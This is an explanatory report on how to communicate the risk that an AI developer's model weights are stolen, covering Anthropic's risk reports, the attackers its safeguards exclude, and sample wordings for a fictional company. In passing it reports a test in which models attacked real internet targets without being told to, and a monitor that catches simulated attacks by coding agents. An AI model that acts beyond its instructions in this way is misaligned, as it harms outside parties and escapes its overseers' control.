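Vicol advises communicators to be specific about where experts disagree. A report on weight theft could give the outlying estimate with its reason: "Two reviewers say 4 per cent. The third says 30, because she thinks the cloud provider's staff could copy the weights." The directors can then ask the provider who has access, which they wouldn't know to ask if they saw only "4 to 30 per cent" or an average of about 13.

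### Revised estimates and excuses for delay

An estimate of the probability of weight theft should change when the evidence does, and a developer can warn people of this. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read an estimate of the size of the British economy, and some also read that it was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available". The warning had no effect on their trust in the source. It may have worked better than "could be higher or lower" because it gave an ordinary reason for the uncertainty.

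Critics can reasonably object that ranges give an excuse to people who want to do nothing. A board that hears "0.5 to 10 per cent" may decide that the experts don't know and put the matter off. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that decision makers may exaggerate their hesitancy to avoid responsibility, or exaggerate their confidence to win an argument. Forecasters can also use ranges to protect themselves from criticism, because a range as wide as "1 to 60 per cent" is very hard to prove wrong.

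The usual reply is that false precision damages trust more later. If a developer says "5 per cent" in January and "9 per cent" in June, people may think that its security has collapsed or that the first figure was careless. If it says "5 per cent (between 2 and 10)" in January, people already know that 9 is possible. This is plausible, but none of the trust experiments described here showed people a figure and then a revised version of it. Vicol reports that trust falls when an event goes against the direction of a forecast, and when the forecaster did not specify the uncertainty.

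A range of estimates is not a good reason for delay when every estimate in it leads to the same decision. The $1 million precaution in the earlier example was worth buying if the chance of a $50 million loss was above 2 per cent. Reviewers who put that chance at 4, 5 and 30 per cent disagree widely, but the precaution is worth buying on any of their estimates.

The decision is harder when the range is 0.5 to 10 per cent, because the lower figures don't justify the precaution. Waiting for better evidence may make sense, depending on what could happen in the meantime. Bush could wait in 2007 because analysts believed that the Syrian reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon. By the spring of 2011, Obama's analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more about the compound, and each week of delay gave its occupants another chance to leave.

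A developer can use its best single estimate to work out roughly what a delay would cost. If that estimate is 5 per cent a year, waiting three months for an inspection carries about a 1.3 per cent chance of theft. With $50 million at stake, that is an average loss of about $640,000, so the delay is worthwhile only if the inspection is quite likely to save the company the $1 million.

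## What do AI developers tell the public about the risk of theft?

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes which attackers it tries to stop and how, and rates broad kinds of catastrophe with phrases such as "very low". It does not say how likely a theft is or how sure its reviewers are, though a developer could publish both. Anthropic plans to release a long risk report every three to six months, so its documents are a good test of how much the public can learn from such descriptions.

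### Ratings of catastrophe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four kinds of catastrophe.

| Kind of catastrophe | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or leads to harm by AI systems | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
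| Better-resourced teams use AI to make new kinds of these weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the February summary gives no percentages for the ratings, so readers can't tell how much smaller "very low" is than "low".

None of the four is a rating of theft itself. Theft is relevant to them only as one way a catastrophe could begin, since a thief can run a stolen copy without the developer's supervision.

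A theft can therefore be fairly likely even when the rating is "very low". Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody steals a model in any given year, and a 1 per cent chance that the stolen copy then contributes to a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a theft that leads to catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent. A company could reasonably call that "very low" while expecting a theft about once every ten years.

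### "Highly protected against most attackers"

Anthropic gives its more capable models a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Among other things, Anthropic says these safeguards aim to make models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It then lists attackers whom this goal does not cover:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by compromising an employee
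- about ten other groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can build new attacks on software flaws that nobody has yet fixed
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with permanent access to the systems that process the weights

Anthropic is open about the reason. Defending against states and sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

Defences that stop "most attackers" can still leave most of the danger, because the attackers they don't stop are the most capable. People without a security background could easily take the phrase to mean most of the danger. Suppose 1,000 groups would like to steal a model. Each year, 990 of them each have a 0.001 per cent chance of getting past the company's defences, and the other ten each have a 2 per cent chance. The company is then highly protected against 99 per cent of attackers, but if the groups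 act independently, the yearly chance of theft is 19 per cent. Without those ten groups, it would be about 1 per cent.

"Sophisticated insider" is also easy to misunderstand. Anthropic defines it as any insider who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The term suggests a trained spy, but an engineer with a grudge and no unusual skills could fit the definition. This is also a reason not to confuse ASL-3 with RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs.

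Calling an attacker "out of scope" means only that Anthropic doesn't claim ASL-3 would stop it. Some people may also wrongly think the attacker is out of scope because it is unlikely to try.

A developer can change which attackers its security standard covers without changing the phrase that summarizes the standard. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to its policy. Before then, according to Anthropic, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Someone who knew only the phrase "highly protected against most attackers" would not have noticed the change.

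The February report also lists ten security controls. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive networks, and another requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. A third makes staff with special privileges on cloud systems log in again every hour, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen login. A specialist can tell from this list which kinds of theft would be harder, but not how often the controls would fail.

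### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. An online forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company did not meet the policy's ASL-3 standard.

The policy's list of attackers that the standard covered included "corporate espionage teams". The post argued that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic offers Claude through all three companies' cloud services, so some of their staff may be able to access machines that process the weights.

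Two replies defended Anthropic. One writer, who referred to the company as "we", thought the standard did cover a partner's employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. This writer had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees, but did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. The other reply argued that the May 2025 amendment put the post's scenario out of scope. A critic answered that the post had already dealt with that point.

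Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because part of it depends on how well the cloud companies keep their own staff away from the weights. The replies also show that people who had studied the policy closely disagreed about whom it covered, so the general public has little chance of working that out from "most attackers". A probability would have had the same problem unless the definition of the event stated whether theft by a cloud company's employee counts.

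### What a one-word change tells readers

During 2026, Anthropic changed one word in its rating of the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. This rating does not measure the chance of theft either, but it shows that a small change in wording can hide a lot.

| Month in 2026 | Document | Rating |
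|---|---|---|
| February | First Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Update on the model Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | "Low", corrected to "very low" |
| August | Second Risk Report | Low |

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the risk "very low", but higher than for previous models. A June summary mistakenly rated it "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected this on 25 June to match the rating in the body of the document. Anyone who had seen only the original summary could have thought that the company had become more worried.

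Anthropic raised the rating in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which several models attempted the same challenge 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet without being told to.

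But the company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", according to the same commentary. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's explanation that it chose "low" out of caution because uncertainty had increased. The new word may therefore reflect more doubt about the evidence, with no change in the company's best estimate. People who saw only Axios' headline would not have known that.

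Numbers could have shown the difference. If the company had published a best estimate of 0.1 per cent both times, but raised the upper end of its range from 0.5 to 2 per cent, readers would have seen that it had become less sure without changing its best estimate.

Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Its models have filters to stop them helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were not running for contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access in that period, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic raised the rating even though it found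 no evidence of worrying misuse when it later searched the conversations it had kept.

The February rating relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. A public statement about weight security could be wrong for the same reason if one of the ten controls wasn't working somewhere and nobody had noticed.

### The August statement on weights

The weight security appendix of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again describes ASL-3 as covering only attackers such as criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new methods of attack.

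The company also gave three reasons why protecting weights will become harder. It is starting to use more data centres, from providers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. And as developers make it harder to distil their models or otherwise misuse their services, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

This is more useful to the public than a word such as "low", because it shows whether Anthropic expects the risk to rise or fall and which attackers it worries about most. A legislator could reasonably conclude that Anthropic does not expect its current defences to stop a determined state, but she would still not know how likely a state is to try.

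The appendix again lists ten controls, but in the public version Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether, for example, there are exceptions to the rule that a second employee must approve access.

The report is more specific about past incidents. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection system to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic reported that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody had accessed any weights. Some people could still mistake this incident for weight theft.

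### Other developers and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first policy in September 2023, according to Anthropic (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and by August 2025 had found measures to protect weights in 11 of them. Nine policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

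Under a capability threshold, a developer must protect a model to a certain standard if the model can do a certain dangerous thing. Crossing a threshold mainly means that a theft would do more harm, though it may sound as if a theft has become more likely. METR also notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the other developers, rely heavily on numerical test scores. Those scores also measure what a model can do rather than the chance that it will be stolen.

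Recommended security levels can be more revealing. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop routine operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own, because it thinks a developer that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe. A legislator can compare the attackers SL4 is meant to stop with those ASL-3 leaves out to see how far current protection falls short of the recommendation.

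According to Anthropic, rules such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have started to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a published framework might contain. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer and drew mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it might not fully comply with either.

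A company can use such a framework to explain how it assesses risks and protects its weights without estimating the probability of theft, so more disclosure of this kind will not necessarily give the public an estimate.

### Should developers publish a number?

A published probability would make it easier to hold a developer to account. If the figure rose from 5 per cent in January to 12 per cent in July, customers and legislators could ask why. A developer that described the risk only in words might call it "low" both times, which would hide the increase.

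Numbers would also help people compare developers, but only if every developer estimated the same event over the same period. Suppose one company includes theft by its own employees and estimates 8 per cent, while another leaves it out and estimates 3 per cent. The first company would look less safe only because it counted more kinds of theft.

Publishing a probability of theft could help attackers, and Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold information that someone could exploit to cause harm. This is a strong argument against publishing a breakdown by method. If a company published a 3 per cent chance of theft through its cloud provider and a 0.2 per cent chance through its offices, a thief would know to try the cloud provider. The argument is weaker against publishing a single total, such as 5 per cent, because a thief couldn't use it to work out how to get in. A total could still help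 a thief if it jumped soon after the company moved its weights to a new data centre.

The company's lawyers might also object to publishing a number. After a theft, people who had been harmed could cite a published estimate of 10 per cent as evidence that the company knew about the danger and carried on, though the company could cite the same estimate to show that it had warned them. If it had published 1 per cent, investors might accuse it of misleading them. A court's treatment of the estimate would depend on the case and the country, but "very low" is safer for the company because it is so hard to prove wrong.

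Critics of numerical estimates also worry about false precision. Anthropic has found it hard to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though it can test the model directly. Nobody can test whether a foreign state will try to steal the weights this year. But a range with an explanation can express that uncertainty more accurately than "very low" does.

A more serious problem is that developers have an interest in publishing a low figure. It reassures customers and investors, and it could take years for anyone to show that it was wrong. If the true chance of theft is 10 per cent a year, a developer that publishes 1 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without a theft.

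But a company that describes the risk in words can also understate it, because it chooses the words. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The company's interest in a low figure is therefore mainly a reason to have someone else make or check the estimate, whether it is in words or numbers.

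### Figures for auditors and regulators

As a compromise, a developer could give an independent auditor its full estimate, including the probabilities for each kind of attacker and each method. The auditor would then publish a range, or state whether the developer's public wording was fair.

METR has already done something similar on a different subject, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the public could not see. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on this private evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

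Anthropic's current policy describes a fuller version of this process. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, which can withhold material from them only for legal reasons. They publish their disagreements with the report and comment on whether the redacted passages affect those disagreements. But the policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

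A regulator could go further by asking every developer the same question, so that the answers could be compared. Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. Such an agency could also ask developers how likely theft is by each class of attacker. But the public would have to trust the agency's judgement, and a leak of the detailed figures could help thieves.

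Developers could also publish test results. Anthropic already does this for other safeguards, and disclosed in its February report that an AI system monitoring its coding agents had caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. For weights, a company could write: "Outside testers tried six times this year to copy a dummy file. They succeeded twice, and our staff noticed one of the two." Unlike a probability of theft, these figures would be observed frequencies, though people would have to trust the company to choose capable testers and report the failures.

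If a developer's main worry is that publishing an estimate would help attackers, it could delay publication. In January 2028, for example, it could release the estimate its reviewers made at the start of 2027, with a list of the weaknesses it had repaired since then. The old estimate would do little to help a thief, but it would let outsiders start a record of the company's forecasts.

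## How would one estimate be explained to the public, a company board and a legislator?

Suppose seven security specialists estimate the chance that a state-backed group will copy the weights of one developer's most capable model within twelve months, whether or not anyone finds out. Their answers are 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 30 per cent, and they publish the middle one, 12 per cent. The estimate allows for the possibility that no state will try. The panel, the developer (called Larkfield here) and all their figures are fictional.

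A newspaper reports the estimate under the headline "Experts: 12% chance AI gets stolen".

### Repairing the headline

Each row of the table makes one more change to the headline.

| New headline | Why the change helps |
|---|---|
| Experts: 12% chance Larkfield's top model gets stolen | "AI" could mean any model from any company, and a theft from at least one of them is more likely |
| Experts: 12% chance someone steals a copy of Larkfield's top model | "Gets stolen" suggests that Larkfield would no longer have its model |
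| Experts: 12% chance state hackers steal a copy of Larkfield's top model | The panel did not consider criminals, or employees acting for themselves |
| Experts: 12% chance state hackers steal a copy of Larkfield's top model in 2027 | Without a date, the theft could happen at any time |
| Panel: 12% chance state hackers steal a copy of Larkfield's top model in 2027 | "Experts" makes seven people sound like a whole profession |

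A headline has room for little more than that, so the article's first paragraph has to explain that the figure is a judgement, that it includes undiscovered thefts and that the specialists disagreed.

The explanation should also say who paid for the estimate. In *Assessing and Communicating the Risks of Terrorism*, Fischhoff describes interviews about a notice telling people to boil their tap water. Many interviewees wanted to know who had produced the notice before deciding how seriously to take it.

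The paragraph also needs to explain what the thieves would get. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Of those surveyed, 45 per cent thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Someone who imagines a database may assume the thieves would get everything people have typed into the tool.

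### A version for news readers

> Seven security specialists paid by Larkfield think there is about a 12 per cent chance that hackers backed by a foreign state will steal a copy of the company's most capable AI model during 2027. Their individual answers ranged from 4 to 30 per cent. The figure is their judgement, not a measured rate, and it includes thefts that nobody discovers. The thieves would get the numbers that the model learned in training, and could run it without Larkfield's safety checks. Stealing the model would not give them access to customers' accounts.

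The range is in brackets after the main figure, as Vicol recommends. The paragraph leaves out the cost of better protection because hardly any of its readers will have to decide whether to buy it.

The rest of the article can change how likely a theft seems. In November 2001, Fischhoff and his colleagues used pictures and a short writing task to make some Americans angry about the September 11 attacks and others afraid. The angry group gave lower probabilities for eight risky events than the frightened group. A theft could therefore seem less likely to readers of an article that makes them angry at a foreign government than to readers of one that frightens them, even if both articles print the same 12 per cent.

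### A version for the board

Larkfield's managers want to buy a system that the panel thinks would cut the chance of theft from 12 to 5 per cent. Their paper for the directors is about half a page long.

> We propose spending $7 million in 2027 to isolate the machines that hold the weights of our most capable model. We asked seven outside specialists how likely a state-backed group is to copy those weights during 2027, whether or not we find out. Their middle answer was 12 per cent without the isolation (individual answers ran from 4 to 30) and 5 per cent with it.

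| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft in 2027 | 12% | 5% |
| Average loss from theft | $24 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the system | None | $7 million |
| Average total cost | $24 million | $17 million |

> The system would lower the chance of theft by 7 percentage points, which is 58 per cent of the present risk. The table is based on an assumed loss to us of $200 million from a theft, and leaves out harm to people outside the company. On that assumption, the system is worth buying if the present chance of theft is above 6 per cent. Six of the seven specialists think it is. The seventh said 4 per cent, because she doubts that any state will try this year. The specialists will not inspect our cloud provider until March, and their estimates could change a lot when they do. They did not consider theft by criminals, or by employees acting for themselves.

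The paper gives the two probabilities first, so that directors can see where the 58 per cent comes from. A director who heard only the 58 per cent could mistake it for the share of attacks that the system would stop.

Directors who doubt the $200 million can instead ask how costly a theft would have to be for the system to pay for itself on average:

$7 million ÷ 0.07 = $100 million

The answer depends on which specialist they believe. Assuming the system removes the same share of the risk in each case, the break-even loss is $300 million if the specialist who said 4 per cent is right and $40 million if the one who said 30 per cent is right. The 6 per cent threshold in the paper depends on the same assumption.

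The table shows the directors the two options side by side, with the arithmetic already done. The University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks* gives doctors similar advice. That advice draws on two decades of research with patients, but Ellen Peters, one of the researchers behind it, had not yet tested which of her five recommendations helps most.

Fischhoff warns experts not to mix informing people with persuading them, because listeners then can't tell how to interpret what they hear. Larkfield's paper is meant to keep the two apart. The managers make the proposal, while the outside specialists supply the probabilities and have no say in whether the company buys the system.

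### A version for a legislator

A legislator has to think about several companies over several years. This briefing concerns a fictional bill that would require all the companies to install the same system.

> Four companies hold AI models that foreign states may want to steal. For one of them, Larkfield, seven specialists put the chance of such a theft in 2027, including one that nobody discovers, at about 12 per cent (individual answers ran from 4 to 30). The bill would make all four companies isolate the machines that hold their best models, at a cost of about $7 million a year each. The specialists think this would cut Larkfield's yearly chance of theft to about 5 per cent. They did not study the other three companies. The table assumes that those companies face the same risk as Larkfield and that this risk stays the same for three years.

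| Chance that states steal at least one company's best model, 2027–2029 | Without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| If the thefts are independent | 78% | 46% |
| If a theft from one company always means a theft from all four | 32% | 14% |

> The true figures probably lie between the two rows, because the companies share some suppliers and face some of the same attackers. If the bill covered only two of the companies, the 78 per cent would fall only to 66 per cent. It would fall by less if attackers turned to the other two. Before voting, members could ask each company who has tested its defences against a state's methods, and whether its staff would notice someone copying the weights.

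Fischhoff notes that people don't realise how quickly small chances mount up over time, which is a good reason to give legislators the three-year figure of 78 per cent. But that figure is much less certain than it looks, because it treats four companies over three years as 12 independent chances of theft.

The specialist who estimated 4 per cent would get a three-year figure of 12 per cent if thefts always happened together, and the one who estimated 30 per cent would get 99 per cent if thefts were independent. A campaigner could quote either figure and truthfully attribute it to a member of the panel.

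The bill's effect is a little easier to estimate. If the system removes the same share of the risk whichever estimate is used, the bill lowers the three-year chance in every case, by between 7 and 33 percentage points. A legislator who doubts every figure in the table can therefore still conclude that the bill would help, if the companies comply and the panel is right about the system.

The board and the legislator could reasonably reach different decisions from the same 12 per cent estimate. The board's table includes only Larkfield's own losses, while the legislator also has to consider people the thieves might harm with the model.

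### Choosing a comparison

A 12 per cent chance is a little lower than the chance of rolling a six with a fair die (about 17 per cent). It is almost the same as the chance of getting three heads in three tosses of a fair coin (12.5 per cent).

But comparing the estimate to dice or coins also suggests that somebody knows the odds. Anyone can work out the chance of a six from the shape of the die and check it by rolling the die a few hundred times, and seven specialists would all give the same answer.

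People react differently when they don't know the odds. Vicol describes an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, with two urns of 100 balls each. One held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people preferred to bet on the colour of a ball from the first urn. A director who hears that theft is "a bit less likely than rolling a six" may think the odds are known, as with the first urn, when the situation is closer to a bet on the second.

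A jar of red and white balls could show both the size of the chance and the doubt about it. The jar holds 100 balls, and nobody has counted the red ones. Seven people look at it through frosted glass and guess how many are red. Their guesses run from 4 to 30, with 12 in the middle. Then somebody draws one ball. This explanation takes too long for a news story but could work in a talk to the board. It still leaves out the attacker's deliberate effort, because the ball is drawn at random.

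Comparisons with plane crashes are worse. Airlines and regulators can count crashes over millions of flights, but nobody has a similar count for weight theft. A passenger's risk is usually given per flight, while the panel's 12 per cent covers a year. Most crashes are accidents, whereas a thief deliberately looks for a way in. Fischhoff gives aviation itself as an example of a field where terrorism may make old statistics invalid.

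The two events also do different kinds of harm, so a writer can use the comparison to make theft seem either frightening or trivial. "Far more likely than your plane crashing" sounds alarming, while "Planes kill people every year, and stolen AI models never have" sounds dismissive, even if it is true. Fischhoff criticises a similar comparison from the 2001 anthrax attacks, that only five people had died of anthrax while motor accidents killed 40,000 a year. He thinks it trivialises people's worries.

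The most useful comparisons are between probabilities of the same event. The board can compare the chance of theft with and without the new system, and the public can compare this year's estimate with last year's.

### When the panel changes its estimate

Suppose that Larkfield has not bought the system, and that in July the panel raises its estimate from 12 to 18 per cent. It could say:

> In January we gave a 12 per cent chance that a state-backed group would copy Larkfield's most capable model within twelve months. We now put the chance for the next twelve months at 18 per cent (individual estimates range from 8 to 40 per cent). Six of us raised our estimates because hired testers copied a dummy file from Larkfield's network in June and its staff did not notice. The panel and the definition of theft have not changed. We have no evidence that anyone has stolen the model.

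The statement gives both figures, so nobody has to rely on a headline such as "Theft risk jumps by half". It also gives the reason for the change, because people might otherwise guess that a theft had already happened.

They also need to know that the panel has the same members as before. If Larkfield had replaced the two specialists who said 4 and 7 per cent with two who said 20, the middle answer would have risen from 12 to 20 without anybody changing their mind.

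If Larkfield had bought the system in January, the panel would instead have to revise the 5 per cent figure, to about 7.5 per cent if the system still removed the same share of the risk.

### After a year without a reported theft

Now suppose that the estimate stays at 12 per cent all year and nobody reports a theft. The panel could say:

> Nobody reported a theft of Larkfield's most capable model in 2027. We had estimated a 12 per cent chance of theft, so this was the more likely result, and we can learn little from it about whether our figure was right. There is also about a 9 per cent chance, by our estimate, that somebody copied the model and nobody noticed or announced it. We have no new evidence about Larkfield's defences, so our estimate for 2028 is still about 12 per cent.

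The 9 per cent comes from Bayes' rule, assuming that one theft in four would have become public by the end of the year.

Some people will still think the panel exaggerated. Collins and Mandel found that when an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a low probability loses more credibility if the probability was stated as a number than if it was stated in words, and Vicol describes a flood experiment with the same result. The panel could publish a draft of its end-of-year statement in January, next to the estimate, so that the explanation doesn't look like an excuse.

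A year without a theft is also weak evidence that the new system works, because Larkfield's chance of such a year is 95 per cent with the system and 88 per cent without it. Fischhoff argues that people should judge leaders' decisions by their quality, not their outcome. For Larkfield's directors, that means asking whether the purchase made sense given what they knew in January.

### Testing a text before release

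Writers already know what their text means, so they have trouble noticing how others will misread it. The best-known way to find out is the mental models method, which Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which may mix facts with mistakes.

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of studies that used the method, lists its five steps. Larkfield could apply them like this:

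1. Ask specialists what affects the chance and consequences of theft, and draw a diagram with arrows between the causes and effects.
2. Interview people from the intended audience, using open questions, and compare their beliefs with the diagram.
3. Survey a larger group to find out how common each mistake or gap is.
4. Draft a text that deals with the most important ones.
5. Test the draft on readers, correct it and test it again.

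The interviews in the second step need only about 10 to 15 participants from varied backgrounds, according to a recommendation cited in *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)*.

Open questions can reveal mistakes that a specialist would not think to ask about. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses. People assumed that it would contaminate their homes for a long time, like toxic waste, when they could easily fix the problem. Interviews about weight theft might reveal that people wrongly think a developer can switch off a stolen copy.

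A short text can't correct every mistake the interviews reveal. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, advise concentrating on the facts that would make the most difference to the most people. If Larkfield's directors all know what weights are, but half of them wrongly think the 12 per cent includes theft by criminals, the board paper should concentrate on explaining that it doesn't.

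The simplest way to test a draft is to have people say whatever comes to mind as they read it. Doctors use another test, called teach-back, in which patients explain what they have understood. The University of Oregon's article advises doctors to ask "Could you tell me how you understand the pros and cons" of a drug instead of "What questions do you have?". A director who has misunderstood the 12 per cent may have no questions because she thinks she has understood it, but explaining it in her own words would reveal the mistake.

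| What a reader might say | How to change the text |
|---|---|
| "Twelve per cent of attacks get through" | Add that the figure allows for the possibility that no state will try |
| "There's a 12 per cent chance we'll hear about a theft" | Move "whether or not anyone finds out" next to the number |
| "The new system stops 58 per cent of hackers" | Give the 12 and 5 per cent first |
| "They'd have my conversations" | Say what the stolen file contains |

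Fifteen readers are enough to find common misreadings but not rare ones. If one person in five misreads a sentence, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen readers will do so. If only one in 20 misreads it, the chance is 54 per cent.

A quiz can also separate people who are wrong from people who are unsure. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three brochures about radon, partly with true-or-false questions that also allowed the answers "maybe true", "maybe false" and "don't know". Larkfield's quiz could include the statement "After a theft, Larkfield would no longer have its model". A reader who confidently answers "true" needs a clearer text more urgently than one who answers "don't know".

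There is less evidence for the mental models method than its reputation suggests. The review found over 100 papers that used it, but only 12 had tested a finished text or video. Eight of the 12 used a control group or another text for comparison, and five assigned people at random. Material made with the method did at least as well as the alternatives in every comparison, though one German study of contraception brochures found no difference on any measure. The researchers often wrote both the text and the quiz, which made it easier for their text to do well. Larkfield could avoid this by having someone else write the quiz.

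*Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk* (Downs, Murray and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial with 300 girls in American cities. Some watched an interactive video about sexually transmitted diseases that the researchers had developed with the method, while others received a book with the same content or commercial brochures. Six months later, the groups did not differ significantly in what they knew, but girls in the comparison groups were twice as likely to have been diagnosed with such a disease.

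This is only weak evidence for the interviews and diagrams. The book contained the same information as the video, so the video's format may have made much of the difference. A later trial of a similar video did not settle the question. Murray, Ashcraft and Downs report in *Evaluation of Video Intervention on Sex-Related Psychosocial and Behavioral Outcomes* that it was too small to detect differences in behaviour.

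Larkfield also has to decide what counts as success. *Communicating radon risk effectively* describes a study that tested six explanations of radon on 2,300 homeowners. The study measured how much people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the radon level in their own homes, and whether they felt they knew enough to make a decision. A one-page fact sheet did badly on all three. An 80-word news item will probably have similar limits, so Larkfield should test whether people understand the 12 per cent estimate and not expect them to learn much about security from the item.

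Even a text that everyone understands can arrive too late to be useful. Fischhoff's team modelled what would happen if everyone received, believed and correctly followed a notice to boil water during an outbreak of a waterborne parasite. In the model, the notice made no difference, because the tests detected the parasite only after it had done its damage. Larkfield's managers should likewise get their paper to the directors while the budget still has money for the new system.
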